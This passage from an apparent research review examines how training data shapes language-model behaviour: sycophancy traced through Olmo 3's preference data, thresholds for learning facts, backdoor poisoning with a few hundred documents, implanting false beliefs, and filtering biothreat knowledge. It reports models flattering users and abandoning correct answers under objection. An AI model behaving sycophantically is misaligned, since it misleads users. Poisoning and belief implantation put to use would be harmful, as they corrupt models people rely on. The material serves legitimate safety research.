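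The weak results could also come from using too little data. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens, the only amount it tested, might not be enough. This is about two-thirds of what Tice and colleagues used late in training. The share was not too low, since OpenAI's documents made up all of the data in their training stage. The reasoning training that followed is another possible cause, because alignment improved during it on nearly all of the conversation tests, regardless of which documents the model had trained on earlier. Baines and colleagues' trading-charter experiment also showed that later training can override midtraining documents.

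## Audits of released training data: where sycophancy comes from

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew which training examples were bad because they had written or chosen them. The developers of an ordinary model don't know this, so when the finished model behaves badly, someone has to work back from the behaviour to the data, which may contain no planted examples.

The best-studied case is *sycophancy*, the tendency of a language model to flatter its users and affirm their beliefs, even mistaken ones. In one form, *sycophantic agreement*, a model gives a correct answer and then drops it because the user objects. Researchers often blame preference training, since people may prefer answers that agree with them. Testing this requires both the training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training, and few developers release both.

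Olmo 3 is one such model, and its preference stage uses DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. DPO makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The model therefore learns from the differences between the two answers, including unintended ones.

### Looking for sycophantic examples

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models in their study had answered correctly, and raised 11 objections to each answer, such as asking whether the model was sure or claiming that a textbook disagreed. None of the objections named another answer. The model dropped its correct answer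 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 31.6% of the time after DPO. The reinforcement learning that followed hardly changed the rate (33.0%).

If the model learned this directly from the DPO data, the data should contain conversations in which a user objects to a correct answer and the chosen reply agrees with the user. Blank and colleagues searched the roughly 260,000 pairs for such conversations. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn, and 11 pairs (0.004%) involve a user correcting a fact. In those 11, the user typically asks the model to add something it missed, and both answers do so. The search found no overt examples of sycophantic agreement.

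A model might also learn from single-turn requests to agree with users in general. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, argue that preference comparisons can favour answers that endorse the user's view, and that training then amplifies this bias. Blank and colleagues had a language model score every pair for agreement with the user and found no such bias. In 3,761 pairs, exactly one answer endorsed a false belief of the user, and that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time. So about 400 pairs, or 0.15% of the dataset, reward agreement with a falsehood, and about 3,400 penalise it. A developer who counted explicit examples would have expected DPO to make the model less sycophantic.

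Other preference datasets show some bias towards agreement. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a similar result for three datasets of human preferences. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This bias may well make some models more sycophantic, but it can't explain the rise in Olmo 3.

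### The difference between two teachers

Olmo 3's preference data has three parts. In about 125,000 pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. This technique, called delta learning, relies on the larger model usually writing better answers, so nobody has to judge each pair. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from the outputs of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs are longer conversations.

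When Blank and colleagues trained only on the delta-learning pairs, the rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 12.5% to 38.1%, according to their detailed results (their main text gives 35%). That was higher than with the full dataset. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs raised it to 21.1%.

The two Qwen models differ greatly on the same test. Qwen3-32B dropped 13.6% of its correct answers, and Qwen3-0.6B dropped only 0.6%. When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the scoring rule that best explains the labels is:

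**score of an answer = ln(p₁ ÷ p₂)**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second models, respectively, would give this answer. Qwen3-32B is more than 20 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to give in to an objection, so this rule favours giving in, even though none of the pairs contains an example of it. As in subliminal learning, a trait passes through data that seems unrelated to it, but here the teachers and the student come from different model families.

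To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). When they reversed the original labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. The reversed dataset had the same texts, so whether a pair encourages or discourages sycophancy depends on which answer is labelled as chosen. Reversing the labels also lowered the model's accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions to 39.3%, from 57.7% with the original labels, but the model could still answer the 1,000 questions used in the sycophancy test.

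Larger models are usually both more capable and more sycophantic, so the student's sycophancy could come from the capability gap between the teachers rather than their difference in sycophancy. In the Olmo 2 pair, the 7-billion-parameter model is more sycophantic than the 32-billion-parameter model (46.4% compared with 27.1%). Preferring the smaller model's answers raised the student's rate to 17.9%, while preferring the larger model's answers left it at 11.9%, which supports the sycophancy explanation. But Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, and preferring its answers still raised the student's rate to 24.5%, so some other difference between stronger and weaker models must also matter.

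Supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen answers raised the rate to just 21.3%. This increase was less than half that from DPO, which used the same requests and chosen answers. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad answers raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. The effect of a given number of examples therefore depends heavily on the training method.

### A signal spread thinly over the dataset

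If a small group of pairs caused the rise in sycophancy, removing them should prevent it. Blank and colleagues measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activity on the sycophancy test, then scored each training pair by how closely the difference between its two answers matched that change. In earlier research, filtering out 30,000 pairs with this method had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%. Filtering out as many as 60,000 barely reduced sycophancy.

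They also tried a method for finding the pairs that should have the strongest effect. It gives a pair a higher score if instructing the model to yield to social pressure makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. With Olmo 3's normal training settings, a student trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs.

The number of pairs made a much larger difference. The table shows the results of training on random subsets of the delta-learning data.

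| Delta-learning pairs | Rate of sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| About 125,000 | 38.1% |

Training on 10,000 pairs had little effect, and it took about 75,000 to match the model trained on the full dataset. Every subset came entirely from the same pool, so the share of faintly sycophantic data stayed the same while the count rose. If the share alone decided the outcome, the sycophancy rate should have been about equal in every run.

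However, each run made one pass over its data in batches of 128, so the number of gradient steps rose with the number of pairs, from about 78 for 10,000 pairs to about 780 for 100,000. The model's ability to tell chosen answers from rejected ones improved along a similar curve. Sycophancy may therefore depend on how thoroughly the model learned the preferences, whether from new pairs or repeated ones. Training on 10,000 pairs for ten passes would help settle this.

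The 75,000 pairs are 29% of the full dataset, so Blank and colleagues conclude that a developer could remove over 70% of the dataset without reducing sycophancy. This holds if the remaining pairs all come from the delta-learning part. Removing 70% at random would leave only about 37,000 delta-learning pairs, mixed with a similar number of less sycophantic ones, and they did not test that mixture. The table also helps explain why filtering failed. Even if all 60,000 pairs that were filtered out had come from the delta-learning part, about 65,000 would have remained there, enough for a sycophancy rate of around 30%.

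The closest thing to a dilution experiment is the comparison between the delta-learning pairs alone and the full dataset. Adding about 135,000 other pairs lowered the rate from 38.1% to 31.6%, whereas a rule based only on the number of delta-learning pairs would predict no change. But the added data included GPT-judged pairs, which also make the model more sycophantic when used alone. The full dataset's rate is close to 29.6%, the average for its two main parts. This suggests that once there is plenty of data, its average tilt toward sycophancy matters more than the number of strongly tilted pairs. The evidence is thin because it comes from single training runs, and using the 35% figure from the main text would halve the drop. A better test would add pairs in which both answers come from equally sycophantic models.

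These results make it hard to say what counts as a target example. The share of target examples in the dataset is zero if only overt sycophantic agreement counts, and 48% if every delta-learning pair does. Neither figure measures how strongly each pair pushes the model towards sycophancy.

A simplified calculation shows how such a weak push can add up. Suppose that each pair pushes the model towards sycophancy by an average amount *d*, with random variation of typical size *s*. After *n* independent pairs, the total push is *n* × *d*, while the random variation adds up to only about *s* × √*n*. The ratio between them is:

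**signal ÷ noise = √n × d ÷ s**

If *d* is 1% of *s*, the signal is as large as the noise after 10,000 pairs and 2.7 times as large after 75,000. A filter that checks one pair at a time would have almost nothing to detect, even though training on all 75,000 has a clear effect.

Changing the teachers works better than filtering. Blank and colleagues recommend taking the chosen and rejected answers from models that are similarly sycophantic. When the rejected answers came from Qwen3-14B instead of Qwen3-0.6B, the student's sycophancy rate was 15.8%, and its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was only one percentage point lower.

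### Whether supervised fine-tuning matters more

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested Olmo 3, the earlier Tülu 3 from the same institute, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 on three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, each model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

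The two studies tested the same versions of Olmo 3, but they asked different questions. The table compares four of their measures.

| Stage | Objection with no alternative (Blank and colleagues) | Objection naming a wrong answer (Blank and colleagues) | Rebuttal naming a wrong answer (Yang and colleagues) | Agreement with the user's opinions (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.5% | 97.5% | 60.5% | 79.6% |
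| DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% | 63.8% | 81.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.0% | 94.5% | 67.9% | 93.5% |

In Yang and colleagues' factual test, the user always names a wrong answer. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3 almost always gave in to this kind of objection before DPO, so DPO could raise the rate only slightly. Neither study found a large effect of DPO in this case. The large increase appears only when the user objects without offering an alternative, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

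Both studies also found that DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to give up correct answers. Its developers had built the preference data from many models' answers. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate of giving up correct answers rose from 11.4% to 27.0%. DPO can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on which models generate the answers.

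For Olmo 3, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions came during reinforcement learning. The developers released the requests and rewards from this stage but not the answers the model wrote during training, so nobody can count how many of those answers were sycophantic.

Yang and colleagues also argue that supervised fine-tuning exposes models to more sycophancy in total than preference training does. They multiplied the number of supervised examples by the number of passes over them, then divided by the number of preference pairs, which gave about 43 for SmolLM3, 17 for Olmo 3 and 7 for Tülu 3. These ratios include all examples, not just sycophantic ones.

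To estimate how sycophantic the examples were, the researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreement with a user's opinion from disagreement. They measured how strongly samples of each dataset activated it. Supervised and preference data had the same average score for SmolLM3. Preference data scored higher for Olmo 3 (0.066 compared with 0.052) and lower for Tülu 3. The researchers then multiplied each average by the total amount of data to estimate exposure to sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning had the greater exposure because it used much more data and the averages were similar.

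There are good reasons to doubt that these scores measure sycophancy alone. For Olmo 3, the highest-scoring datasets consisted mainly of mathematics problems and Python exercises. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring texts often include named people and cheerful words, so the scores may partly reflect tone. Strengthening the direction barely changed how sycophantic Olmo 3's answers were. The delta-learning and GPT-judged pairs also had similar scores (0.069 and 0.061), although in Blank and colleagues' experiments the delta-learning pairs raised sycophantic agreement about three times as much as the GPT-judged pairs did. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't establish what caused the behaviour.

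The exposure totals also treat one supervised example as equal to one preference pair. The same chosen answers had less than half as much effect in supervised fine-tuning as in DPO, so the totals can't show which stage contributed more. The stages are hard to separate as well, because models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the supervised data and may have passed on sycophancy that began with human preferences.

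### Different kinds of sycophancy

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a broader explanation for these disagreements. They tested 13 versions of models from five families, including Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 but not Olmo 3. They separated how much a suggestion affects a model from how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. Their starting point is the gap between the model's own answer and the one that the user suggests:

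**gap = ln(probability of the model's answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer)**

The *push* is the amount by which a suggestion reduces this gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. For example, if a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, the gap is ln 8, or about 2.1. A push of 1.5 would be too small to change this answer, though it would change one with a gap of 1.

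Post-training made the models two to twenty times as firm by a similar measure, the top answer's lead over the second most likely one. As a result, they often switched answers less often than their base models when the question included a suggestion, even though the suggestion pushed them just as hard. A drop in switching is therefore not enough to conclude that training has removed a model's tendency to defer to users.

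When a question came with a suggested answer, every base model gave the suggestion some weight, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. This kind of deference therefore begins in pretraining. The base models that the researchers could test mostly did not drop an answer after a bare objection, but every post-trained model did. This behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in Olmo 2.

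This supports part of each of the other studies. Supervised fine-tuning can introduce the tendency to give in, as Yang and colleagues would expect, and DPO can strengthen it, as Blank and colleagues found. Blank and colleagues don't report a result for the Olmo 3 base model, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the 12.5% rate came from supervised fine-tuning. A single threshold for "sycophancy" would be misleading because training data from one stage can affect one kind and leave another unchanged.

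### Varying the share of explicit examples

None of these studies varied the share of overtly sycophantic examples, and no published experiment seems to have done so while keeping their count fixed. The closest experiment, in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), tested examples that discourage sycophancy. Wei, Huang and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user gives an opinion about a claim, but the correct answer doesn't depend on that opinion. They fine-tuned several sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM on these examples mixed with ordinary instruction data in different proportions.

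One test used absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, that the user claimed to believe. The larger models agreed with these sums much less often after training on a mixture in which only 16% of the examples were new. Higher shares made little further difference, unless the mixture contained no ordinary instruction data. On political and philosophical questions with no correct answer, sycophancy kept falling as the share rose, and the largest reductions came above 66%. One possible reason for the difference is that the training claims all had correct answers, so they resembled the sums more than the opinion questions.

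These runs can't separate the effect of count from that of share, because Wei and colleagues normally trained for 1,000 steps, so a higher share also meant more of the new examples. They also varied the length of training, and most of the change on the sums came within the first 500 steps, so further exposures added little, at least on this test. A direct test of the unwanted behaviour would put the same number of openly sycophantic answers into preference datasets of several sizes. The rest of each dataset would have to be pairs whose two answers are equally sycophantic, since ordinary preference data can contain a hidden bias for or against sycophancy.

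## Experiments on how often a fact must appear to be learned

Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data. No filter catches every document, so filtering works only if the remaining text mentions a fact too rarely for the model to learn it. How often a model must see a fact to learn it is hard to study with real facts, because ordinary text states them in too many ways to count. Researchers therefore invent facts and control exactly how often each one appears.

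### Invented biographies in web text

In their experiments with invented biographies, Gu and colleagues gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Each biography is about 100 tokens long. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthplace is", and counted only an exact completion as correct. Random guessing would be right 0.44% of the time.

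The experiments used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on mixtures of biographies and web text. The table shows the results for a model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies. Each recall figure is an average over three runs.

| Share of biographies | Times each biography appeared | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 100 | 0.4% |
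| 20% | About 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | About 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | About 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | About 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | About 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | About 450 | 58.1% |

A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, changed even more abruptly. Its recall was near zero at a share of 30% and about 80% at 40%. The model's prediction error on the biographies also changed suddenly, so the jump isn't just a result of counting only exact answers as correct.

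The models had enough room for the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated in *Physics of Language Models* that a well-trained model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, or about 820 million bits for the 410-million-parameter model. The facts in its 1.28 million biographies amount to only about 60 million bits. Gu and colleagues think the model used its capacity for the web text instead of the biographies.

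### Longer training at a low share

In the table, the count and the share rise together. If the count alone decided the outcome, a model could make up for a low share by training for longer. The number of exposures is:

**exposures per biography = share × training tokens ÷ tokens in the set of biographies**

The training needed to reach a given level of recall would then be inversely proportional to the share, so halving the share would double the training needed. Gu and colleagues tested this on 70-million-parameter models with shares from 20% to 80%. The results fit the prediction above 40%, but below that the training needed grew much faster than predicted as the share fell.

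A power law fitted to shares between 30% and 55% implies that halving the share requires about 14 times as much training. At a lower share of 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as much training as the power law predicted, and more than twice as much as an exponential curve predicted.

The most extreme case is the long training run described earlier, in which the 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures at a share of 20%. The 410-million-parameter model also recalled almost nothing at that share after about 200 exposures to each biography. At a share of 40%, it recalled 80% of the facts after about 100 exposures, so doubling the exposures did not make up for halving the share. Recall might still have risen with more training, but the smaller model had already trained on more than 7,000 tokens per parameter, over eight times the ratio for the 7-billion-parameter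 Olmo 3.

### Fewer facts, repeated more often

Surprisingly, Gu and colleagues found that removing some of the biographies helped. If biographies still make up 20% of the training data after half the people are removed, each remaining biography appears twice as often. The table shows runs with the 410-million-parameter model. The published scores appear to cover all 1.28 million people, so for runs with people removed, the last column estimates recall for those who remained.

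| People in the data | Share of biographies | Training tokens | Exposures per biography | Exposures per billion tokens | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 20% | 32 billion | 50 | 1.6 | 0.4% |
| 1.28 million | 20% | 128 billion | 200 | 1.6 | Near zero |
| 1.28 million | 30% | 32 billion | 75 | 2.3 | 0.5% |
| 800,000 | 20% | 32 billion | 80 | 2.5 | 2% |
| 720,000 | 20% | 32 billion | 89 | 2.8 | 70% |
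| 640,000 | 20% | 32 billion | 100 | 3.1 | 74% |
| 1.28 million | 40% | 32 billion | 100 | 3.1 | 80% |
| 320,000 | 20% | 32 billion | 200 | 6.3 | 93% |

Ranking the runs by exposures per billion training tokens also ranks them almost perfectly by recall, which jumps between 2.5 and 2.8 exposures per billion tokens. The exact position of the jump is uncertain because the researchers lacked the resources to repeat every experiment. Neither the share of biographies nor the number of exposures explains the results. At a share of 20%, recall ranged from almost nothing to 93%, and with 200 exposures per biography, it was near zero in one run and 93% in another.

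Learning here therefore depends on each fact's share of the training data rather than that of the whole set of facts. At the jump, one biography makes up less than 0.00003% of the data. The biographies as a group needed such a large share only because there were so many of them.

An experiment with real biographies supports this. Gu and colleagues took the opening paragraphs of 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, with ten paraphrases of each, and continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a mixture that was 10% biographies. Keeping only half the people quadrupled the number of birth dates the model learned. They also added very short versions that stated only the name, birth date and occupation, without raising the share of biographies. Each fact then appeared about three times as often, and the model learned about 20 times as many. So even for a single topic, the share of tokens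 can be a poor guide to how much a model learns, since a short text can state a fact as clearly as a long one.

The researchers also varied the batch size while keeping the number of exposures the same, and the results hardly changed. Doubling the batch size puts twice as many biographies into each gradient step, so learning seems to depend on frequency per token rather than per step. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, hypothesize that learning a backdoor depends on the number of steps with poisoned data.

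### Rarer facts and larger models

Gu and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of Olmo 2's pretraining tokens, so a 30% threshold, taken literally, would mean that models learn nothing from it. Any one hazardous topic probably makes up an even smaller share. The threshold for a single fact is more useful, and it falls as models get larger.

To measure how fast it falls, the researchers divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared with very different frequencies. All the biographies together made up only 1% of the data. They trained models of several sizes and looked for the frequency at which recall dropped below 80%. It followed a power law:

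**threshold frequency ∝ model size^(−1.15)**

Each doubling of model size therefore lowers the required frequency by a little more than half. Existing models show a similar pattern on real facts. On about 14,000 questions drawn from Wikidata, larger Llama, Qwen and Gemma models generally knew about more obscure subjects, and the minimum popularity a subject needed for a model to know about it again fell roughly as a power of model size. Popularity was measured by Wikipedia page views, which are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data.

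Gu and colleagues also found abrupt jumps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but these runs are weak evidence about large models. They trained the smaller model on only 2 billion tokens with 20,000 biographies, and the larger on only 1 billion tokens with 10,000 biographies, which is less than one token per parameter in both cases. Models trained so briefly may fail to recall facts because they have barely started learning, not because the web text has used up their capacity.

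*Hubble* provides better evidence at this scale. It inserted texts, including invented biographies, into its training data. All the inserted texts made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset, which had 100 billion tokens. After 16 exposures to a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on that dataset could almost always pick out a missing personal detail when it had the rest of the biography and a list of possible answers. It did much worse with only the person's name.

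Sixteen exposures in 100 billion tokens is 0.16 per billion. The 410-million-parameter model needed about three exposures per billion tokens, and extending the power law from there gives roughly 0.1 per billion for a model with 8 billion parameters. The two figures are close, even though *Hubble*'s test was much easier and the extrapolation covers a twentyfold increase in size. If the frequency needed is about 0.1 per billion, a model of this size would need about 16 exposures in a compute-optimal dataset of 160 billion tokens, but about 600 in a dataset as large as Olmo 3's.

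Still larger models show no sign of a single sharp threshold for a whole topic. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

**quality = σ(α × log₁₀ P + β × log₁₀ S + γ)**

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. P and S together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in works on a topic raised the quality score by about 0.08, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by about 0.22 within the Llama family.

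The curve for a topic can be gradual even if each fact has a sharp threshold, because every topic has both famous works and obscure ones. As a topic becomes more common, more of its facts pass the threshold. But Smith and colleagues did not control what the models trained on. In any given dataset, a topic with more works has both a higher count and a higher share, so their results can't separate their effects.

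### How many exposures are enough

The number of exposures still matters when facts come up often enough. In *Physics of Language Models*, models stored two bits of knowledge per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only one bit after 100. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar curve for invented facts in models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

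Allen-Zhu and Li also tested dilution with "junk" text that contained none of the facts of interest. When there were seven junk tokens for each useful one, models that saw each fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models that saw each fact 100 times without junk. Increasing the exposures in the diluted data to 300 raised this to a third, and 1,000 exposures raised it to about three quarters.

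The useful data made up only 12.5% of these mixtures, but extra exposures helped far more than they did in Gu and colleagues' runs at 20%. The type of filler text and the number of facts differed, and either could explain this. Putting a special marker before every useful text cut the loss from 20-fold to twofold. The marker seems to have worked like a backdoor's trigger, by helping the model separate one kind of text from the rest.

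Studies of natural text are harder to interpret. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, from early in training onwards. But *LMEnt* (2025) describes many exceptions in a model with 1 billion parameters, which learned some facts that appeared no more than ten times and forgot others that appeared over 1,000 times. Counting mentions of a person or place may also overestimate how often the model saw a fact, since most mentions don't state it.

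Timing explains some of the exceptions. When *Hubble* inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. The model memorised the same texts more strongly when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run.

The wording of the examples also matters. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters either on repetitions of a single statement or on varied examples of the same fact. When questions required applying the fact, the models trained on repetitions often gave approximately correct answers, but they gave fewer exactly correct ones than the models trained on varied examples.

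### False facts in models that already know better

Most of the invented biographies contradict nothing in the web text. Teaching a model a claim that conflicts with what it has already learned takes much more data. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on synthetic documents that all supported one false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. The model typically began to answer as if the claim were true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Still more documents helped when the claim contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity.

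For the more plausible claims, repeating a much smaller set of documents many times worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones when the length of training was fixed. For one implausible claim, however, cutting the number of different documents to 2,000 lowered the share of answers that matched the claim from 80% to 50%.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts at once. The model accepted them 8% of the time after training on one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. The training data contained only these documents, so each fact's share stayed the same while the count rose. So either the higher count or the longer training that came with it made a difference, up to about 100 documents per fact.

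*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* has the best test of dilution with a fixed number of false documents. It trained three small models on 40,000 documents supporting a false claim, mixed with up to 80,000 ordinary web documents. The web documents clearly weakened the false belief in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but had much less effect on Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that a small Qwen model kept its false beliefs when they diluted 8,000 documents with web text. These experiments lowered the share only to about a third, so they provide little evidence about facts that are rare in pretraining data.

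### One association and many facts

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, while a small model learned almost nothing from 3,000 exposures. Model size explains much of this difference, since Souly and colleagues' smallest model was more than eight times as large as that small model.

The power law for single facts could even produce a nearly constant count in experiments like theirs. In compute-optimal training, the amount of data grows in proportion to model size, while the required frequency falls slightly faster than model size grows. Multiplying the two gives:

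**required count ∝ model size × model size^(−1.15) = model size^(−0.15)**

The required count would fall by a little over a third as models grow from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In Anthropic's charts, the larger models needed somewhat fewer poisoned documents than the smallest one. The main comparison therefore can't show that backdoors follow a different rule from facts.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) shows these opposing effects separately. The researchers mixed benchmark questions into the training data and measured how much this raised a model's score on them. The gain grew with model size when the amount of data was fixed, and shrank with more data when model size was fixed. When both grew in the compute-optimal proportion, the gain showed no clear trend.

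When Souly and colleagues varied the amount of data over a fourfold range without changing the model, learning of the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents in a way that learning of the biographies did not. If the backdoor had required a certain frequency, four times as much data would have needed four times as many poisoned documents. But as described earlier, the backdoor took hold in those runs at a lower share of poisoned documents than one that had failed.

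One likely reason is that learning the backdoor's single association helps the model predict a long stretch of text in every poisoned document. Knowing one person's birthplace helps it predict only a few tokens, and doesn't help it predict anyone else's birthplace. The biographies were also random, so the model could not work out one fact from another.

Dangerous knowledge lies somewhere between these cases. A hazardous field contains many separate facts, but they are connected, and textbooks and papers repeat the basic ones in many forms. A large model would probably learn the basic facts whatever else was in its training data. Dilution is more likely to keep a model from learning details that appear in only a few documents, and this protection weakens as models get larger.

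Procedures may be easier to learn than isolated facts, because every example reinforces the same method. Gu and colleagues tested this by taking a collection of mathematical web pages and adding worked examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers. When the collection made up half the training data, a 70-million-parameter model solved 60% of new problems after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples, which were less than 0.01% of its training data. In a run of 32 billion tokens, however, a model of the same size had recalled 60% of biographical facts only when biographies made up more than 45% of its training data.

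## Filtering experiments on dangerous knowledge

A developer who wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model can't set how often each fact appears in the training data, as researchers can with invented biographies. The developer can only remove the documents that a filter catches and train on the rest. *Filter recall* is the fraction of target documents that the filter catches. *Precision* is the fraction of the removed documents that really are target documents. Recall determines how much target text remains:

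**leftover count = (1 − recall) × original count**

A filter with 98% recall misses one in 50 target documents. If the developer replaces the removed documents with other text to keep the dataset the same size, the share of target text also falls to a fiftieth of its original value. Most filtering experiments work this way. They can show that filtering reduces a model's knowledge, but because the count and the share fall together, they can't show which one matters.

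### Filtering text about biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They tried to filter out knowledge related to biological threats. Their blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from scientific papers on the subject. A small classifier can then review the flagged documents and restore those that look harmless to the training data. Even when the classifier reviewed data from both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the compute used in training.

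In the strictest version, the researchers removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The blocklist caught 98% of the targets in labelled test documents, but most of what it removed was probably harmless. In a much laxer version, the researchers put back every flagged document that the classifier rated below 50%, which reduced the share of pretraining documents removed to 0.94%.

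The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. A high score doesn't always require knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a harder test, which gave the model each answer separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to them.

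| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Multiple choice | Harder test | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

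All four filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on the harder test. On the multiple-choice questions, filtering removed between a third and a half of their lead over guessing. Average scores on four general tests fell only slightly, even in the worst case, and most of the apparent gains came from a single test. Returning nearly half of the flagged midtraining documents to the training data made no clear difference to either measure of biological knowledge.

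O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered model scored lower partly because filtering had also removed practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 100,000 further multiple-choice examples. Both improved by about two points, so the gap between them remained. Some of the filtered models' remaining score may not reflect real knowledge. When the researchers trained filtered models on papers that a language model had rewritten to contain false biology, scores often rose. The researchers suspect that these documents helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

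If 0.94% of the pretraining documents were targets, there were about 3.9 million of them, and a blocklist with 98% recall would have missed about 77,000. The real number could be much higher, because the labelled targets were mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and the blocklist may miss more of the informal web text. Souly and colleagues' models acquired a backdoor from 250 documents, yet the models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance on the harder test after seeing perhaps hundreds of times as many target documents. The missed documents contained at most one of the listed terms, so the models probably learned less from them than they would have from the removed ones. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to apply the backdoor threshold to scientific knowledge.

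O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can't easily work out an obscure experimental result it hasn't read, but it can be rude without having read any particular document. The paper cites earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training.

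### Anthropic's experiment

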